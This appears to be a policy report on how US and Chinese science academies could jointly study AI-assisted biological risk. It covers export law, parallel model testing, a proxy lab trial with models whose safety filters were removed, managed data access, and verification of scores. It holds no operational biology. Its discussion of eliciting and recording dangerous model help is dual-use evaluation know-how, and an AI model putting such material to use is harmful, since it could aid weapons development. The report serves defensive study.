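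Officials in both countries can search phones and laptops, so members should carry a clean computer that holds only material ready for publication. This also deals with export controls, since an American who takes controlled software to Beijing on a laptop has exported it. Meeting in Singapore would avoid American visas and Chinese exit bans, but export controls apply to the information wherever the meeting is held.

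### A harmless test and five ways to complicate it

Suppose an American university and a CAS biology institute each download the same open-weight AI model. They ask it 200 questions about growing baker's yeast, as a harmless substitute for dangerous work, and publish the questions, methods and scores. They use no biological samples and no personal data. A foundation pays the American researchers, and CAS pays its own scientists.

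This test should need no American licence. The model is already public, the results count as fundamental research, the institute is not on the Entity List, and nobody shares human data. In China, the 2024 exemption for academic cooperation should cover the scores. The CAS scientists would still need their employer's approval, and permission to travel if they wanted to meet.

Private funding matters because a US policy of July 2026 bars federal money for life sciences research involving an "entity of concern". The ban includes purely computational work, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). A proposed rule due in December would extend the Wolf Amendment's approach to all federal agencies, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science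 collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026).

| Change to the test | Rule that now matters | What the academies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A company lends unpublished model weights | Export controls of the company's home country | Get the weights classified, and perhaps a licence, before sharing them |
| The American team adds the genomes of 200 Americans | Justice Department data rule | Show that the exchange is not a banned transaction, or leave the data out |
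| The Chinese team adds the genomes of 200 Chinese people | Human genetic resources rules | Let the Chinese partner obtain any approval and report the data |
| A listed CAS institute replaces the biology institute | Entity List | Share only published material, or apply for a licence that BIS would probably refuse |
| The teams keep some results secret | Export controls and possibly Chinese secrecy law | Check the withheld results before either team shows them to the other |

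Unpublished weights are the hardest case to predict. They are an input to the test, so the exemption for research results does not cover them. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule and not enforce it. A lawyer would need to check what has replaced it, and general controls could still apply. The easiest solution is for the company to keep the weights and let both teams query the model online. The Chinese team would then see the model's answers without holding a copy of the weights, although the company might still block users in China.

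Whether a university can work with a listed institute depends on how it interprets the exemption. The yeast test could go ahead under the wording of the BIS rule, because everything the Americans share is public or will be. But the exemption would not cover the partnership at all under the University of South Florida's interpretation. If the institute's only role is to supply computers, it would be simpler to choose another institute.

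Keeping results secret is the change most likely to happen by accident. A team might start with yeast, find that the model gives surprisingly good advice on something dangerous, and decide not to publish it. By then the Chinese team may already have seen the answer. The academies should agree before the test that any team that gets such an answer will stop, tell its own lawyer, and send nothing abroad until the lawyer replies.

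The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Justice Department both give written opinions on how their rules apply to a planned activity. The American academies should request these early and include an exact list of the models, data and institutes involved. The Chinese Academy of Sciences would have to make equivalent enquiries in China, and the American academies should ask it to name the office that gave each approval.

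## Doing the research without spreading dangerous information

A joint study could comply with the laws of both countries and still help someone make a biological weapon. To show that an AI model gives dangerous help, researchers have to get that help from it, write it down and check whether it is right. Their notes would then be useful to anyone trying to make such a weapon.

The academies also have to consider the rivalry between their countries. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a team that explained how it got a high score from a model might help the other country's companies improve their own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Each government may also want to keep its rival from learning exactly what its own best models can do and where they fail.

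The academies should decide separately what each side may see and what the public may see, because the readers who pose the most risk can differ between biology and AI. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) argue in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that governments can already make any DNA they like, so the main task is to stop that ability from spreading. Publishing a dangerous biological detail would therefore usually do more harm than letting a few Chinese or American virologists see it. For a technique that improves AI models, the rival country's scientists may be the readers to worry about.

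A study of synthesis screening could rely mostly on documents and interviews. But the committees would need experiments to find out how much AI helps a beginner or whether DNA companies' checks are working.

### Parallel testing

In parallel testing, each side tests its own country's models and shares only the scores. It could work like this:

1. The two committees agree on what to measure, how often testers may repeat a question, what other software the model can use, and how to mark the answers.
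2. Each team writes its own sensitive questions from a shared outline and keeps them at home. The teams also write one set of harmless questions together, for instance about growing baker's yeast.
3. Each team puts both sets of questions to its own country's models. Both teams also put the harmless set to the same open-weight model.
4. The teams exchange scores in broad bands. They keep the sensitive questions, the answers and their testing techniques to themselves.
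5. The committees compare the scores and write down what they can conclude.

The harmless questions show whether the teams work the same way. If one team gets 60 percent from the open-weight model and the other gets 40 percent, their methods differ, and there is little point in comparing their other scores.

The Open Skies Treaty, an arms control agreement, is a precedent for the broad bands. As Bucknall and colleagues describe it, countries let others fly over their territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The visitors could see enough to be reassured but not everything. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty, so carefully limiting what a rival can see does not guarantee that an arrangement will last.

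The main scientific weakness is that one team's sensitive questions may be harder than the other's, so the scores would be better for tracking each country's models over time than for ranking the two countries.

Written tests also reveal little about practical work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model on one test of laboratory troubleshooting scored 43.8 percent, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own fields. They warn that such a result does not show that a model can get someone through a whole experiment. Researchers have to watch people work to find out whether it can.

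### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

In a proxy study, people do harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

They started with the skills someone would need to make a virus from its genetic code. They then chose five harmless tasks that use those skills: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring RNA. The tasks used unrelated materials, so participants could not combine their results into anything dangerous.

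The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

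The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The groups differed by only one person, so the result does not show that AI made people worse at these tasks.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In the cell task, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, though the difference could have been due to chance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

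After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

How the participants used AI helps explain why the effect was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. The models often suggested the wrong materials for the DNA task. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

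The trial does not settle how dangerous today's models are, because models have improved since 2025 and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Chan and colleagues also mention a later analysis that argues people exaggerate how hard it is to learn practical skills without a teacher.

This design suits two rival countries because the teams could exchange methods, data and mistakes without giving away anything dangerous. They would find it harder to judge whether a harmless task is a fair substitute for a dangerous one. Only someone who understands the dangerous work can judge that, and explaining the judgment in detail might itself be hazardous. Each country's specialists could make the comparison privately and report only whether the substitute was easier than the dangerous task, harder, or about as difficult.

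Harmless substitutes would also work for testing synthesis screening. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file that their programs flag as a virus, so customers can check that the software is running. DNA companies could agree to flag a harmless sequence in the same way, and the committees could then order it from companies in both countries. This would show which companies screen their orders, without anyone looking for gaps in the screening.

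### How many people a trial would need

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. Far fewer people succeeded, so the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose the two academies wanted to detect a doubling from 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent. By the usual standards, they would want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size (the study's power). They would accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there was none. The usual formula for the number of people in each group, *n*, is:

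n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI, and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With the two rates filled in:

n = 7.84 × [(0.066 × 0.934) + (0.132 × 0.868)] ÷ (0.066)²

n = 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356 ≈ 317

The academies would therefore need about 320 people per group, or 640 in total, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They would need about 350 per group if they used the more cautious test that Hong and colleagues chose because so few people finished. They would not need to add more people to allow for dropouts, because Hong and colleagues counted dropouts as failures, so the 6.6 percent already includes them.

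The same formula shows how much the answer depends on the size of the effect and on how many people succeed without AI.

| What the trial should detect | Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect Hong and colleagues planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% | About 70 |
| A doubling of the rate for the core sequence | 6.6% | 13.2% | About 320 |
| Their later estimate for the core sequence, a 1.32-fold rise | 6.6% | 8.7% | About 2,500 |
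| The difference they saw in the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% | About 200 |

A trial with 2,500 people in each group is unrealistic. The academies could instead choose a measure that requires fewer participants. If they recorded how far each person got, as Hong and colleagues also did, they would learn something even from people who failed to finish.

### What two countries gain by pooling, and what could spoil it

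If China and the United States shared the 640 participants equally, each country would need 160 people per group, still twice as many as in the Boston trial. At 39 sessions of four hours, the full trial would take about 100,000 hours of participants' laboratory time, so sharing it would help a great deal. The academies would also find out whether a result from mostly American undergraduates holds elsewhere.

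But differences between the groups could make the pooled result hard to interpret. Two weeks of laboratory experience may mean watching a demonstration at one university and doing the work oneself at another. Hong and colleagues also required participants to know enough English to follow technical instructions. Chinese participants would mostly work in Chinese, and a model may give better answers in one language than in the other.

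The comparison group may be the biggest problem, because uplift depends on what people can do without AI. YouTube was the most helpful resource in Boston, but it is blocked in mainland China, where participants would use other video sites and search engines. If those were less helpful for this work, the same AI model would appear to provide more uplift in China.

The two teams would probably test different models as well. If AI helped more in one country, nobody could tell whether the cause was the people, the language, the internet or the model.

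The teams can remove the effect of different starting skills in the two countries by randomising participants separately in each. They should compare Chinese AI users only with Chinese internet users, do the same for the Americans, and then combine the two estimates. This does not help if AI is more useful in one country than in the other. If AI doubled success in the United States and made no difference in China, the average would be wrong for both countries.

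Testing whether the effect differs between the two countries would take about four times as many participants as detecting the effect overall, even if the difference were as large as the effect. Each country's estimate would use only half the participants, and the difference between the two estimates would include the errors of both.

A third group in each country, using the same open-weight model, would at least separate differences between models from differences between people, but it would require another 160 participants per country. The teams should also fix the model versions at the start. In the Boston trial, participants gained access to newer models partway through, which makes it harder to say which models the result applies to.

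A pilot with a few dozen people in each country would be a more sensible start for the academies than a trial this large, which two committees with three staff each could not run. The pilot would show how many people succeed without AI, which Hong and colleagues guessed wrongly, and whether the translated instructions mean the same thing in both languages.

### Leaving sensitive material with a third party

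Sometimes scientists cannot check a study without seeing its dangerous parts. Under managed access, a third party keeps that material and releases it only to people with a good reason to see it.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) does this for a 2025 study by Microsoft and its partners on synthesis screening. IBBIS is a non-profit that began work in 2024, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the arrangement.

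The researchers sorted their data and software into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive programs. A scientist who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If they approve it, the scientist signs an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, and receives the material.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the cost permanently. The journal *Science* accepted these terms, and Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such a system.

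A joint study could copy most of this, but the academies would have to make sure the third party treated both sides equally. IBBIS grew partly out of proposals by NTI, an American organisation, so CAS might want a say in who sits on the committee. A committee that approved most American requests and refused most Chinese ones would soon lose CAS's support, even if each refusal was reasonable. The committee's members should come from both countries and elsewhere, and they should explain their refusals in writing.

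NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) likewise recommends that developers restrict access to the tools themselves more tightly as the risk rises, while balancing security against fair access for legitimate users. The vaccine coalition CEPI plans to use access tiers for both dual-use data and data covered by international sharing agreements.

A clause on destroying files caused trouble for the Galveston and Wuhan laboratories, so the agreements should also require the third party to keep a permanent record of who received what. Export rules would still apply to anything the third party sent.

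### Grading biological data by risk

The academies would need to agree on which material belongs in which tier. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that someone could use to train a biological AI model. These are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main controls |
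|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the levels below, which is true of most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access and a log of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that might cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity and a physical security key |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure computer system |
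| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than known natural ones | Screening beforehand and the closest monitoring |

For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their programs to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before anything leaves the system. Health researchers in England already use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records.

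The proposal covers only new data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. It would lift the restrictions on data about any disease causing a major outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent American board to write the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They point out that some committees at the US National Institutes of Health have taken months to decide who may see genetic data, and that scientists can rarely appeal.

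The levels still need testing. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data on how a virus behaves are especially useful for training dangerous models, but they acknowledge that some models can predict this behaviour from genetic sequences alone. If models get better at this, some data now on a low level may need to move to a higher one.

They also say that the system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. This makes it a good subject for the two academies. The academies could compare how they would grade the same harmless examples, while each country kept its own data, which both countries regard as a strategic asset. For their own study, the academies could agree to exchange nothing above level 0.

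### Comparing data without showing it

Researchers in both countries have already built a system that lets people compare sensitive data without revealing it. The system, SecureDNA, is free software that checks DNA orders against a list of controlled sequences. Its developers, Baum and colleagues, include scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company BGI.

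A DNA company's computer divides an order into short pieces and turns each piece into a code with the help of several separate servers, none of which can read the order. The software has already turned the controlled list into codes in the same way. The database compares the codes and reports to the company only whether any of them match. This keeps the list secret from the company and the contents of harmless orders secret from the database.

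The company also receives a signed and dated record of the check. Baum and colleagues have used the system on 67 million letters of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China.

The academies could use a similar method to find out, for example, whether their lists of controlled organisms overlap. The method would not help them judge an AI model's advice, because it can only detect matches. The record shows that a company checked the orders it submitted, but not that it submitted all of them.

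### Deciding what to publish

A study with sensitive results would need people who can recognise an information hazard, in addition to the National Academies' ordinary reviewers. Hong and colleagues used a ten-member advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the trial's design, considered the risks of publishing the results and then authorised publication.

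It is a good model, but two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group with an obvious interest in the result. The researchers limited any influence by registering their plan in advance. The academies should also keep sponsors off the panel.

In parallel studies, each academy should have its own panel check its report for dangerous information before anyone abroad sees it. If a Chinese reviewer is the first to notice a dangerous paragraph in an American draft, the information has already reached China. A small joint panel, with a chair from a third country, could then review the joint summary.

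Reasonable reviewers will disagree about how much to publish. Before publishing its study, Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold more. The tiers at IBBIS were a compromise between these views.

The academies should agree in advance on what happens when one side objects to publishing a passage. The objection should identify the passage and explain how it could help someone do harm. The joint panel could then have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to find a safer version, for instance by removing a method but keeping the conclusion. If the members still disagree, they should leave the passage out of the joint summary and publicly say so.

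Neither side should be able to use this procedure to hide an embarrassing result. The public needs to know if a model gave beginners substantial help, and the academies can publish that finding without including any of the model's answers. The chair should reject objections that concern a country's reputation rather than a danger. An objection from one academy also should not stop the other from publishing its own national report. Such a veto would create legal problems for the Americans as well.

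An academy that finds a serious weakness that a company can fix should tell that company first. Microsoft and its partners, for example, worked confidentially with DNA companies and others for ten months, and delayed publication until most of the companies had better protection. The academy could tell its counterpart that it is withholding a finding and when it expects to publish, without saying what it found.

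### Checking the scores

If teams share only scores, a team might report falsely low ones to protect its companies from regulation or to hide how good its models are. It might also get low scores honestly, because its testers did not try very hard.

Some checks are easier for Americans, who can download many of the best Chinese models and test them themselves, while Chinese scientists cannot download the leading American models. To make the arrangement fair, American companies would have to give access to a neutral tester, perhaps the Singapore AI Safety Institute. If they refused, CAS would have good reason to doubt the American scores.

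Each team should also commit to its choice of models and questions before it starts testing. It could publish a list of the models and a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. After testing, it would publish a fingerprint of the answers too. The team could then keep both files secret but could not replace them without being detected.

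A neutral checker could visit each country and mark a random sample of the stored answers again, without needing to take anything home. If a team had falsified one mark in ten, a sample of 30 would include at least one false mark about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure systems that let outsiders test a model while the test questions stay private.

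A trial with human participants needs similar precautions. In Boston, an independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, so the researchers could not put the best students in one group. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. In a joint trial, a statistician from a third country could assign the groups for both teams and hold the results until both had finished.

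None of these checks would catch a team that deliberately asked its questions badly. The harmless questions offer some protection, since a team that does well on those and poorly on everything else should have to explain why. The committees should also report how many attempts each team made and how much time it spent, and mark whether each score was checked by an outsider or reported by one side alone.

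## Political opposition and the link to official talks

Some people in both countries think the academies shouldn't work together at all, and good methods would not change their minds. Some of their arguments are strong. The academies would also have to decide how closely to tie a joint study to the two governments' own talks about AI, which have moved quickly since May 2026.

Much of the political background below comes from general knowledge and still needs checking against the original sources. This applies to the congressional and State Department reports, the Chinese foreign ministry's 2022 claims, the figures on investigations, the Soviet seismic project and the history of the Biological Weapons Convention.

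### American objections

The most common objection in Washington is that China's armed forces can use whatever the country's civilian scientists learn. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages laboratories, companies and the military to share research. Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick argued in Defense One in 2019 that biology had become a priority of this policy. They cited a Chinese military textbook that discussed "specific ethnic genetic attacks".

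Members of Congress have applied the same argument to scientific cooperation in general. In June 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, led a group of Republicans who asked the State Department to let the US-China science agreement lapse. A 2024 report by the same committee and the House education committee, *CCP on the Quad*, counted nearly 9,000 papers that had both American defence or intelligence funding and co-authors in China. About 2,000 of them had authors with ties to China's defence research and industry.

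The number of papers is a poor measure of what China gained, because anyone could read most of them. But scientists who work together also gain skills and contacts that are never published, and the committee was right to worry about those.

Cooperation in biology raises the further suspicion that China may still have a biological weapons programme. The State Department believes that China had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s; China says it never did. In its 2024 report on arms control compliance, the department said it could not tell whether China had eliminated the programme, and raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. It said that Russia and North Korea, by contrast, have such programmes now. A critic who cites the report as proof of a current Chinese programme is overstating it.

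The Chinese military would learn very little from a study of DNA screening if the committees used published material and national totals, since a state laboratory can already make its own DNA. The objection that joint research would help the Chinese military is much stronger, and still holds, for joint laboratory work or shared techniques for testing AI models.

Some former officials reply that the United States also learns from such contacts. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, defended official AI talks on these grounds in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She said that talking shows Americans where China is going with AI and what has gone wrong there, but she also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. This last point may persuade a sceptic in Congress, but American supporters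 would do better to leave it out because it would alarm any Chinese official whom CAS had asked to approve the study.

Critics also say that joint work lends respectability to institutions that have not earned it. If the academies put their names on the same cover, readers may assume that CAS is as free to publish as its partner. James Le Duc used the American academy's name to recommend his Wuhan partnership, which gives this objection some force. Parallel reports, in which each academy vouches only for its own work, would reduce the problem, as would a list of what each side was not allowed to see. Neither would remove it, so the National Academies would have to decide that the study's benefits outweighed what remained of the problem.

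The complaint that China's promises cannot be checked has a recent example in military AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

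The objection that China might break its promises mostly does not apply to a joint study, because a study involves none. It would apply to a recommendation that was useful only if China kept its word, but the committees could limit themselves to recommendations that do not depend on trust, such as DNA screening.

### Chinese objections

Chinese officials have their own suspicions about US military biology. In March 2022 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, and called on it to open Fort Detrick, the US Army's medical research base in Maryland, to outside inspectors. The Pentagon replied that it helps other governments make their own laboratories safer. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, where Russia claimed to have found one.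 When Russia proposed a UN inquiry that November, only China voted with it.

The claim about weapons laboratories is therefore weak. China does have a fair complaint about 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose companies' secrets. Chinese diplomats still raise the rejection when the United States questions China's compliance.

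A joint committee could not settle either country's accusations and should say at the start that it will not examine state weapons programmes. It should also choose its members with critics in both countries in mind. David Franz, who was to chair the Wuhan workshop with Yuan Zhiming, came from the US Army's institute at Fort Detrick. A Chinese critic could object to him, and an American critic could object to the speaker from China's military medical academy.

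Chip controls cause more day-to-day resentment. On 12 November 2026 a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, accused Washington of calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again, extending them to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

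In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reply that the safety talks should exclude export controls. This is sensible, but it mostly suits the side that has imposed the controls. A study of DNA companies needs no advanced chips, so the dispute gives CAS no practical reason to refuse, though it could give Chinese leaders a political reason.

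The deepest Chinese worry is that Americans talk about safety to hold China back. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from aisafetychina, collected Chinese experts' opinions on the dialogue in May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both sides to exchange safety reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using security as a reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

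Some Americans have given her reason to worry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has written that one goal of the talks should be agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is a mistake and that Beijing would see pressure over open models as a disguised attempt to make China less competitive.

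Access to AI models is also unequal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to that model and a safer version of it, but later lifted the order for the safer version. As of July, only approved American users could use the strongest version. CAS scientists on a joint committee might reasonably ask why they should discuss the dangers of models they are not allowed to try.

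This objection would probably stop a joint study of open-weight models. It is a weaker objection to joint work on DNA screening, because the checks would apply equally to American and Chinese companies. That holds only if the two committees write the standard together, so the Americans should not arrive with a finished draft.

Other Chinese experts seem to want cooperation similar to what the academies could offer. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's security centre, called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects where both countries clearly share the risk. Her examples included agreeing on terminology, comparing ways to evaluate AI safety, and running joint or parallel exercises. She named biosecurity as a field where AI might give small groups new ways to attack.

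### Scientists who have learned to be careful

The political arguments have already made scientists less willing to collaborate. Joint US-Chinese papers fell 18 percent between 2017 and 2022, according to the Quincy Institute. The fall was probably due partly to the pandemic, which stopped visits, and partly to investigations in the United States.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking universities about scientists who might not have declared their foreign ties. By 2023 it had identified 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and 103 had lost their jobs, as Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science*. In a 2024 paper, Ruixue Jia and colleagues examined the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists and found that, after the investigations began, those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with partners in other countries. The researchers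 could not rule out every other explanation, but the comparison group makes the pandemic a less likely one.

The Justice Department ran its own campaign to catch economic spies, the China Initiative, from November 2018 to February 2022. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases, only 19 of which included a charge of violating the main law on economic espionage. Almost 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then.

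Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 65 percent worried about working with China. Anxious scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower.

A joint study would need these scientists most, since many of them know both languages and both scientific systems. They also have the most to lose if a later Congress or attorney general decides that the study was a mistake. Many of the NIH cases were about ties that scientists had failed to declare. The National Academies could therefore write to each American member's employer before the first meeting, describe the work and the Chinese participants, and keep the reply. This record would make a charge of concealment hard to sustain, though it would not protect anyone from a change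 in the law.

There seem to be no comparable published figures for China. A CAS scientist who got into trouble over contacts with Americans might simply stop answering email.

### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It went badly, partly because the delegations did not match. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade.

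That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement, but MacCarthy and Schonander say that each country already wanted such a policy for its own reasons and that the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

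At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement did not specify what they would cover. The talks did not begin within that time. When reporters asked on 7 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would say only that the two sides were in communication (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

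Two weeks later, the teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Then, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House text did not give a start date for the channel, define an incident, or specify what information each side would share, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom (2026).

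The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The US government calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Reports also differ on when it began. In the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* counted the September exchange as the first round, with Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent in charge. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* called the November meeting "inaugural".

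It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no other report seems to give that date. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. A few news searches up to 4 December found no report that the governments had held the meeting or postponed it. This is only weak evidence that they did not meet, since they may have done so without saying much about it.

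No one appears to have published an agenda for the official talks. In September Bessent said that future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak. On 10 November he listed testing models before release, human control and the incident channel, but did not mention biology in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Biology may well come up, but the academies should not assume it will.

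### What academies could give the diplomats

Unofficial scientific work has prepared the way for governments before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake sensors near the two countries' nuclear test sites. That July, American scientists began taking measurements in Kazakhstan. As in a US-Chinese study, one partner was a private organisation and the other a state academy.

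When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. But the project had shown that the Soviet government would let foreigners take measurements on its territory. In August and September 1988, the US and Soviet governments each measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Their 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests took effect in 1990, with new rules for checking compliance.

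The Reagan administration was already promoting its own method of measurement, so the scientists can't be credited with all of this. But they did make it harder to argue that the Soviet side would never accept inspection. Harmless test orders to DNA companies in both countries could have a similar effect on a small scale.

They could also help with the unfinished parts of the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a way to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

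That threshold would be too late for biology, where it would be better to hear of a problem before anyone fell ill. An academy committee could suggest a lower one. For example, one government might notify the other if an AI agent in its country tried to order controlled DNA from a company in the other country. The committee could work through a dozen hypothetical cases like this and record where the American and Chinese members disagreed. Diplomats would find this record more useful than another general statement that AI is risky.

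Testing before release is another subject on which the academies could contribute to the official talks. Bessent expects the governments to exchange methods, and Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The academies could suggest how to report the results of biological tests without revealing the test questions.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practice, with no trading of concessions. An academy report would fit easily into such talks but would be much less welcome in a negotiation, where each government would look in it for demands the other might make.

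### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has more than 180 member countries, is the other obvious place to take the results. It has no inspectors, and its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Two years later the group came close to agreeing on a scientific advisory body like the one the InterAcademy Partnership had rehearsed in Trieste, but it could not reach consensus. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". A system designed by one country seems unlikely to earn everyone's trust, so a joint Chinese and American assessment of what AI can and cannot detect would be useful.

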